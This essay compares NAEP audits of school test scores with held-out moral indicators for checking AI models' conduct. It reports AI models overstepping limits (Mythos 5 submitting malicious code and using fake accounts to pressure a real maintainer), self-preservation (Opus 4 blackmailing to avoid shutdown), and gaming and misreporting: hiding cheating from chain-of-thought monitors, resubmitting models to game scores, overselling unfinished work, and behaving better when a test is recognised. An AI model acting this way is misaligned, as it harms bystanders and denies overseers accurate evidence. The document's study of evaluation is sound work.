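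An audit can become too imprecise to be useful well before anyone abolishes it. If NCES tested half as many schools and students in each state, the typical error in a state's two-year change would rise from 0.047 SD to about 0.066 SD, which is more than the average gap between state tests and NAEP.

So far, the core of NAEP has survived. Testing for the 2026 round ended on March 20, and scoring was nearly complete by mid-May, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *May 2026 General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026). At the same meeting, the board restored some of the canceled tests and offered states the option of getting their own results, for free, in eighth-grade science, eighth- and twelfth-grade civics, and twelfth-grade reading and mathematics. The board's chair, Mark White, a Tennessee legislator, hoped that more states would use the results to push for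 better schools. More state results would give auditors more trends to compare, but state officials would also have more NAEP scores to worry about.

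## Could a held-out moral indicator audit an AI system as NAEP audits schools?

AI developers face the same kind of problem as a state that judges its schools by a test. When they train a model on some measure of good conduct and its score rises, they need to know whether the model also behaves better in situations the measure doesn't cover. The measure they train on is the target indicator. A held-out moral indicator is a second measure of the model's moral conduct or judgment, which they keep out of training and use only as a check.

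*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about which measures developers should train on, describes one target indicator in use. In the original version of Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, a model answered prompts known to provoke harmful replies and used written principles to criticize and revise its answers, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, another model rated the first model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Anthropic trained the first model to get higher ratings.

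| In schools | In AI development |
|---|---|
| School and its teachers | Developer |
| Students | Model |
| Teaching | Training |
| State test | Target indicator |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | Moral conduct wherever people use the model |
| NAEP | Held-out moral indicator |
| Score inflation | The part of a gain on the target indicator that does not reflect better conduct |

The problem is worse for AI because a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the ratings that nobody at the company has noticed. Training reinforces whatever earns a higher rating, whereas teachers have to notice a pattern in old tests before they can drill students on it.

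### An example with honesty

Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest by rewarding it for admitting when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. The developer also wants the model to report truthfully on its own work. For the held-out indicator, the developer gives the model long programming jobs, some of them impossible to finish, and records whether the model admits in its final report what is missing.

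From one version to the next, honest answers to the factual questions rise from 70 to 90 percent, while honest reports on the programming jobs, the held-out indicator, rise from 50 to 55 percent. The held-out gain is only a quarter as large. As in a school audit, the 15-point difference could be inflation, or it could reflect a legitimate difference between the two indicators.

Such a gap is plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the post cites, complains that current models oversell incomplete work, play down its problems and fail to mention obvious flaws unless asked. The post's author is more optimistic and considers current models honest in most contexts, except for cheating and poor work on long tasks.

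### When answers and conduct disagree

An incident in July 2026 shows how much a model's conduct can differ from its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found no real-world harm.

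Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's work until just before it submitted the code. To this they added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

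With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A target indicator made of direct questions would have given Mythos 5 a good score here, while a held-out indicator based on its conduct would have shown the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the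 researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three Anthropic models.

### Would it meet the conditions for an audit?

An audit test has to cover much the same domain as the high-stakes test but sample it differently, as the honesty example does. If the held-out indicator consisted of more factual questions like those used in training, the same habits would raise both scores and hide the inflation. Real progress in honesty would barely raise the score if the indicator instead consisted of questions about the ethics of war.

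It is harder to keep people from preparing for a held-out moral indicator than for NAEP. NAEP produces no school scores, but the indicator scores one company's model, and the company may want to advertise the result. To prevent preparation, the company has to keep the indicator away from the people who train the model, or give it to an outside body.

Outside bodies have less power over AI developers than NCES has over states, which cannot stop it from publishing their results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of Anthropic's safety claims, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their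 conclusions. They expect different terms in future. AISI had much better access to the July incident because it had run the tests itself.

The same test takers also have to take both tests. For AI, this means giving both indicators to the same version of a model, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so their results apply more to the models than to the products customers use. They also left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it so often identified the situation as simulated. That was sensible, but it resembles the exclusions in Kentucky, because an average over the remaining models does not measure the missing one.

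In some ways an AI audit is easier than a school audit. Researchers can give a model the same test hundreds of times, and it won't remember earlier attempts unless something carries them over. They can also replay a moment with one fact changed, which they can't do with students. But running one scenario many times is a bit like testing many students from one school. The result is precise for that scenario but doesn't show much about others.

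### Should developers train on the better measure?

Matt MacDermott, whose 2025 argument is discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, thinks developers should not train on the held-out indicator, even if it captures good conduct better than the target indicator does. His argument concerns alignment, which UK AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. An aligned model could still do harm if its developer had bad intentions, but the reasoning applies equally to a test of moral conduct.

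MacDermott imagines developers with a list of training ideas, only 10 percent of which produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to evade because a small change to a misaligned model would let it pass.

The developers could save the test until a model is fully trained. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea from the list, until one passes. This is selection, because the test affects which finished model they keep but not how any model is trained. Alternatively, they could penalize a model during training whenever it fails. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 models under each method.

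| | Aligned models | Misaligned models | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models trained | 100 | 900 | |
| Models that pass when developers only select by the test | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Models that pass when developers train on the test | About 100 | About 900 | About 10% |

The 50 percent follows from the assumptions, while the 10 percent is a judgment about how training works. MacDermott expects a misaligned model to usually change just enough to pass, because that is a smaller change than becoming aligned.

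MacDermott describes two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so anyone can look up the translation before claiming the money. Bob makes the same mistake as a publisher who lets applicants study the 40 words on a vocabulary test.

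An OpenAI experiment described in the post supports the concern about training. Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks while a monitor checked its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of cheating. For example, the model might make a program pass its checks without doing what it was supposed to. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

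Selection has its own drawbacks. In MacDermott's example, only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six models, on average, for each one they could keep. Half of those they kept would still be misaligned. MacDermott also concedes that selection achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If only 1 percent of models are aligned, and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, then a model that passes has only a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

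### If the training ideas fail together

The calculation assumes that each training idea has an independent 10 percent chance of success. A commenter on MacDermott's argument objected that the ideas are likely to succeed or fail together. Alignment may be easy enough for many of them to work, or so hard that almost none do.

In an extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 percent. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10 percent, because the two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions and cancel out. After four failures and a pass, the chance is about 1 in 6,600. If the ideas were independent, it would still be 50 percent, however many earlier models had failed.

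The truth probably lies between these extremes. Even if alignment is fairly easy, some ideas will presumably fail, and a test could still identify them. But a developer who has discarded several models should trust the next pass less than the first table implies.

### When training on a measure might help

Another reply to MacDermott is that training on a test can make more models aligned, even as it makes the test less informative. Bayes' rule shows the trade-off in terms of odds, the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't:

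odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are even. If training on the test made aligned and misaligned models equally likely to pass, training would have to make more than half of all models aligned to do better than selection. If aligned models were still three times as likely to pass, training would have to make more than a quarter of all models aligned.

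This could happen if training on the test affects a model before it can evade the test, and the good habits last. Evidence from schools offers some support for the idea that pressure on an imperfect measure can produce real improvement. After No Child Left Behind, most of the state test gain in fourth-grade mathematics also appeared on NAEP, though the gain in eighth-grade reading did not.

Developers can also use a good test before they train the final model, by trying their training ideas on cheaper trial runs and dropping the ideas that keep producing models that fail. This teaches them more than discarding expensive finished models one at a time. But it is still a form of selection, so the test will lose some of its value if they do it often enough.

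The post recommends training on some of the available measures, perhaps many, and keeping the rest for evaluation. It cites a few results suggesting that such training may be safe if the measures are strong and varied enough, but warns that it could teach models to hide misconduct. For an audit, it seems best to train on the measures most likely to improve conduct and hold back others that differ from them in both content and form, since holding back near copies would be like auditing a state test with last year's version.

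### Models that recognize a test

Students may try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count, and if their effort fell over time, score inflation would look worse than it is. A model that recognizes a moral test may instead behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Growth in this recognition, called evaluation awareness, would hide inflation on the target indicator.

Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, *r* its rate of misconduct when it doesn't, and *s* its rate when it does. The rate an auditor observes is:

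observed rate = (1 − a) × r + a × s

Two versions of a model could both misbehave in 40 percent of the situations they classify as ordinary work and never in those they classify as moral tests. If the older version identifies 2 percent of tests as tests and the newer one identifies 80 percent, the misbehavior rate observed in testing falls from 39.2 to 8 percent, although users would see no improvement.

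Something like this may have affected AISI's tests. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which a model working on a simulated hacking exercise had a chance to attack outsiders. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table also gives the main reason that appeared in each model's chain of thought when it did not complete an attack.

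| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
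| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 appear far safer, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, though 45 percent of its answers mentioned alignment when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better conduct.

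The last column shows why even a score of zero calls for caution. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to, so it might do worse where attacks are easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave moral reasons or cited the limits of the task, but these reasons are less reassuring because it so often suspected a test.

An auditor could try to correct for evaluation awareness by keeping only the runs in which the model never mentions being tested. But a model might recognize a test without saying so. The remaining runs may also differ from the discarded ones in other ways, such as offering fewer opportunities for obvious misconduct.

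### Models that think nothing is real

Models can also behave worse in a test than outside it. If a model concludes that the people and computers around it are simulated, it may see no harm in attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish this suspicion from the suspicion that someone is testing the model's alignment. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32 percent may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

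Dismissing such results would be a mistake, however. In July, Mythos 5 also described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise, but they were real. Even during ordinary use, some models have stated that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

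Good conduct in a test is harder to interpret. Monitors gave a more accurate picture of Atlanta's schools in 2010, but a model that recognizes monitoring may behave well only while it is being monitored.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues partly from the company's own alignment tests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because tests had shown them to be safe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a weak basis for auditing future models, which will be more capable.

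### Who decides what counts as better conduct?

NAEP's governing board can agree on a mathematics framework. People may argue about how much probability an eighth grader should know, but they agree on the answer to a given probability question. In moral matters, they disagree both about what a test should cover and about the answers.

In 1950, homosexual acts were a crime in every American state, and a moral test written then might well have marked tolerance of them as wrong. A model that became more tolerant would have scored lower on that test, and an auditor who trusted the test would have mistaken the model's moral progress for decline.

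Present-day disputes can have the same effect. Suppose a held-out indicator gives equal weight to telling the truth and to respecting users' choices about their own lives. A new version of the model gains 10 points on truthfulness but loses 10 on respecting choices, because it argues more with users who plan to do something dangerous. Its overall held-out score stays the same, so if its score on the target indicator rises by 10 points, the whole gain looks like inflation. But someone who thinks the model ought to argue with those users would count the 10 lost points as 10 gained. By that person's standards, the held-out score also rises by 10 points, which matches the gain on the target indicator.

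This disagreement is deeper than the one over state standards, where critics of NAEP audits wanted to change the weight given to probability but didn't dispute which answers were right. A developer can also change what it wants. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic's constitution now includes a detailed description of the character its models should have. A model that follows the newer document might lose points on an indicator based on the older principles, and the gap would reflect the developer's revised views.

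Auditors could limit the disagreement by measuring only conduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as lying about unfinished work or attacking bystanders. This makes the audit more credible but narrows the conclusions it can support, since a model that never attacks strangers' computers might still give cruel advice.

Auditors could also ask groups with different moral views to write separate answer keys, and score the same answers with each key. If the model's gain on the target indicator exceeds its gain on the held-out indicator under every key, disagreement between the groups can't explain the gap. Similarly, some inflation remained in the five-skill mathematics example under the state officials' own weights.

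A third approach is to compare a model's stated standards with its conduct. A model that had really come to a different moral view should show it both in its answers and in its work on tasks. In the simulated replays, Mythos 5 continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. An auditor can notice that mismatch without a moral theory, but the method would miss a model that consistently followed terrible standards.

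Auditors would also need to check the facts a model relies on. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the file didn't show whether the maintainer was a person. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and whenever a model used one, it was arguing that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. People with very different moral views could agree that attacking a real maintainer was wrong, and whether the maintainer was real was a question of fact.

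## How long would a held-out moral indicator stay unoptimized?

No source measures how long a held-out moral indicator stays unoptimized. NAEP has been useful as an audit test for more than 30 years, but it is a poor guide to how long a moral indicator would last, because states get new reading and mathematics results only every two years and few decisions about schools depend on them. AI developers can consult an indicator far more often.

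*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how quickly the uses can add up. Each team of five AI agents spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would reduce deception, flattery and eight other kinds of misconduct. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150 that the researchers' system had scored. NAEP, at its pace of one result every two years, would take 300 years to produce 150 results.

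To judge whether an indicator is still unoptimized, it makes more sense to count the decisions that depend on it than the years since someone wrote it. A decision depends on the indicator if a different score would have led the developer to keep a different model or change the training differently. Staff could run an indicator every day without harming it, as long as nobody acted on the results and the questions didn't leak. If they used it to choose among 100 models, its scores could become misleading in an afternoon. The count is only a rough guide, because redesigning the training around an indicator affects it more than choosing between two finished models does, and a leak can ruin an indicator that nobody has used.

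### Picking the best of many models

Take an indicator with 1,000 independent questions and a model whose true pass rate, over all the questions that the designers might have asked, is 80 percent. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 points

If a developer tests 100 equally good models and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, or a little over 83 percent. The table shows how this gain from luck depends on the number of models and questions.

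| Equally good models tested | Expected bonus for the best, with 1,000 questions | Expected bonus for the best, with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

The bonus is only noise. The chosen model is no worse than the others, and its expected score on 1,000 new questions is still 80 percent. In practice, some models will be better than others. If their true pass rates had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the top scorer of 100 would score about 4.5 points above the average, and about half of that lead would come from a higher true pass rate.

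Exploiting a flaw in the indicator can do more harm. Suppose an automated grader gives credit to any answer that contains an ethical warning, and 5 of the 100 models have learned to add one. Their scores rise to 86 percent, but they behave well in only 75 percent of real cases, because they warn users and then help them do harm anyway. One of the five will almost certainly get the best score, so choosing the top scorer would be worse than choosing a model at random. New questions would not reveal the problem if the same grader marked them.

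Testing more models also makes it more likely that one of them exploits a flaw. If one model in 100 does this, the chance of including at least one such model is about 10 percent when testing 10 models and 63 percent when testing 100.

Companies have used this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation of models with an average score of 1,200, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of that increase reflects real differences between the simulated versions, but the study also found that companies could get a higher score by submitting identical or nearly identical versions.

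Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own winning scores and used separate measures to limit it. For each kind of misconduct, their agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and never saw another that the researchers had held out. The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it could no longer serve as an independent check on that choice. They used Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke misconduct in longer conversations, as the final check instead. But in another experiment in the same study, agents worked directly on improving the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

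### When scores guide the next attempt

A bad result often leads a developer to redesign the training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes one case. In up to 96 percent of runs of a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic revised its safety training, and reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that test. The company was right to fix the problem, but a perfect score is now weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere, because Anthropic had this test in mind when it made the changes.

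Statisticians call such reuse adaptive, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate the danger with random data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could truly predict more than half of the labels. They trained on half of the examples and reserved the rest as a holdout set for checking the result. Then they combined 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves. The combination got more than 63 percent of the holdout labels right, but only about 50 percent on fresh data.

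*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to raise a test score without any training data. Someone submits random answer sheets to a yes-or-no test, keeps the ones that score above 50 percent, and answers each question as most of those sheets do. With 100 sheets and 1,000 questions, the combined answers would score about 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for the luckiest single sheet. With 1,000 sheets, they would score about 71 percent, compared with 55 percent for the luckiest. A developer who kept every small training change that seemed to raise a moral indicator, and combined them, could unintentionally inflate the indicator in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

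### How to reuse a holdout set

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout that reveals as little as possible about the holdout set. It compares the scores on the training data and the holdout set. If the two are close, for example within 4 points, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63 percent.

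Leaving out a constant and a slowly growing factor, the number of holdout examples it needs is at most proportional to:

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × √B

Here m is the number of queries, τ is the largest acceptable error, β is the chance that the guarantee fails, and B is the budget. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set. The budget matters much more because it has to grow more slowly than the square of the number of examples.

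The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed population and that the analyst can reach the holdout set only through Thresholdout. Its constants are also so large that the theorem would require about 5.5 million questions to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95 percent confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and got good results in their experiment with looser ones.

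Thresholdout would need some changes to suit a moral audit. It saves its budget by returning the training score whenever that score is close to the held-out score. But a held-out moral indicator is supposed to differ from the target indicator, so the two scores would often be far apart, and each large difference would use up part of the budget. The developer would need a better initial estimate of the held-out score, perhaps from a public set of questions written in the same way as the secret ones.

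Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for competitions in which people submit many entries. If a new entry beats the entrant's previous best score by a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded off. If not, it repeats the old one. This hides the small differences in score that an entrant could otherwise combine.

With k entries and n questions, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 but the second by only about 1.26. No method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n). The Ladder sets no limit on the number of entries or on how people choose them, but it too assumes independent questions from a fixed population. It also guarantees an accurate score only for the best entry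 so far, so a developer could not use it to learn how much worse a failed model was.

Several teams inside a company might want to use the same indicator. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so an indicator used by ten teams would need about ten times as many questions as one used by a single team. Halving the error would take about eight times as many questions.

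Real competitions can go much better than the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries by 200 teams in a contest on the machine learning competition site Kaggle and found little overfitting (adapting to the particular test questions instead of the general task). They suggest that many people use a holdout set much as the Ladder does, checking only whether the latest attempt is clearly better than the last.

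Both methods are meant to keep the score on a particular set of questions close to the score on all questions of the same kind, but neither can repair a flawed indicator. If a grader rewards insincere warnings, both scores will be misleading about conduct even if they are close.

### What fresh versions of old tests found

Researchers can check for overfitting by writing a new version of an old test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image recognition programs. They gathered new pictures from the same sources and followed the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new pictures was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

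That looks like inflation, but a fall in accuracy can have several causes. If L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are the true error rates in the populations from which the two sets come, then:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The three terms are overfitting to the old test, a difference between the two populations of pictures, and sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, sampling error was only about 1 point either way.

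The newest programs lost the least accuracy on the new test. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most results on the old test. On CIFAR-10, the best program's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while an older method's fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The programs also stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were probably a little harder, even though the team had tried to match the originals.

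The arithmetic test GSM1k gave a less reassuring result for some models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular public test. The new problems did not seem harder. People solved an average of 4.36 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 of the old ones. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22 percent of the time, barely more than chance.

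Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, and several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorized them. But the most advanced models did about equally well on both tests, and even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems.

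Image recognition programs and language models could have overfitted in different ways. People selected and adjusted the image programs by their test scores, but normally trained them on pictures that weren't in the test. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, which can include the test itself. The two studies suggest that leaked questions can be a greater danger than ordinary reuse of a test, although a moral indicator with a weak grader might not withstand reuse as well as a test of labeled pictures.

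### Leaked questions

Contamination has since become a problem for the most advanced models too. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on it 18 months after publishing it. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and for some tasks each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem.

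Flaws in the tasks increased the effect of contamination on scores. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. Some required a particular name or feature that the instructions never mentioned, so a model that had never seen the answer could write a good solution and still fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's release notes.

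OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement test. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70 percent were sound, at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks.

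A private moral indicator should last longer than these public tests, so their dates can't be used to estimate how long it would last. But it could leak through discussion as well as through copies of its questions. For example, the blackmail scenario became famous, and later models may well have been trained on text about it. An article explaining what the model did wrong would give them the information they need to recognize the test and pass it.

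### Training on something similar

A developer can also spoil an indicator by training on a measure that resembles it. Anthropic trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to its tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples of good behavior in these scenarios reduced misconduct on the tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the values behind the behavior, misconduct fell to 3 percent. But this training did not improve the models' results on the company's broader, held-out alignment assessment.

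Anthropic then tried training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These were very different from the tests, in which the model itself had to decide what to do. The new training improved test results by the same amount with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an older version of the held-out assessment. This closely parallels a school audit, because two kinds of training produced similar gains on the target and only the held-out measure showed which gain was broader.

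Chen and colleagues similarly found that the improvement did not generalize when their agents worked on a single benchmark. With three to five different benchmarks, the top method beat the untreated model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misconduct. A varied set of target indicators can therefore produce real gains that a held-out measure can confirm.

Anthropic ran an alignment assessment during the training of the Claude 4 models and responded to the problems it found. The assessment is held out only in the sense that the company kept it out of the training data. If a company also uses such an assessment to decide which training data works best, the assessment becomes a target through selection and redesign, though more slowly than if models trained on it directly.

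A stricter approach is to leave out any question whose subject overlaps with the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this in a study of how training on one kind of bad example can make a model behave badly in other areas. The researchers sorted their test questions into 15 subjects and, for each model, dropped the subjects that matched its training data. For example, they did not count requests for malware when testing a model trained on insecure code. However, this can remove many questions about one kind of misconduct and hardly any about another.

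### What a model can work out for itself

A model may know which answers people want without having seen the questions. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a multiple-choice test of alignment twice. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The paper cites this as evidence that the questions measure obvious misalignment. The result also shows that keeping the answers secret would do little to protect this sort of test.

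Evaluation awareness could also affect an indicator the first time anyone uses it, so counting decisions gives no warning of this problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added one line to a programming task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's hardly changed. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice.

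### Making an indicator last longer

The easiest remedy is to use the indicator less. A developer could narrow 100 models down to 3 with other measures and consult the held-out indicator only for those. The selected model's expected gain from luck would fall from about 3 points to 1. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests that scientists do something similar by exploring one set of data freely and using another only to confirm their findings before publication. But the developer might discover misconduct late and have little information about what caused it.

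A limit on uses fails if people can get around it by hiding bad results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* therefore recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including scores for private versions, and cap how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Publishing every score would show outsiders how many attempts a company made before getting a good one, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to prepare for the test.

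Developers can also settle for just a pass or fail on each model. Twenty such answers can come in about a million different sequences, each of which might lead a developer to a different twenty-first model. If the indicator stops answering after two failures, there are at most 211 possible sequences. Dwork and colleagues show that the risk of a misleading score grows at most in proportion to the number of sequences. With 1,000 questions, the chance that the score of a model chosen in advance is off by more than 8 points is at most about 1 in 180,000. Multiplying that by a million gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing, but multiplying it by 211 gives about 1 in 860, which is still a useful guarantee.

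Even a pass-or-fail result is unreliable if the developer can keep retaking the test. With a pass mark of 82 percent, a model whose true rate is 80 percent has about a 6 percent chance of passing on a single try, but a 69 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries. Chen and colleagues have already caught AI agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

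Pass-or-fail answers also make an audit harder, because an auditor needs to compare the size of the gain on the held-out indicator with the gain on the target indicator. An outside body could solve this by keeping the full scores, calculating the gap between the two gains, and telling the developer only whether the gap is acceptable. It could release the full record once the developer had stopped using the indicator.

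Outside custody would also keep the questions away from the people who design the training. But to test a private model, the custodian usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, which makes them less secure. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought companies typically would not train on the questions, but kept a few other questions in reserve in case they did. An outside body also needs money, expert staff and the developer's cooperation, and it can't prevent selection on the scores if it reports every score to the company.

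Fresh questions protect against memorization, but good ones are hard to produce. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems for GSM1k. They dropped 689 because a second solver got a different answer or the problem failed for some other reason at that stage, 44 because they failed a quality check, and 170 more to match the old test. Those were grade-school arithmetic problems, where people agree on the answers, and moral scenarios would be harder to write. A new set might also be more difficult than the old one, as the new pictures probably were in Recht and colleagues' study. If the same people wrote the new set or the same grader marked it, it could have the same flaws as the old one.

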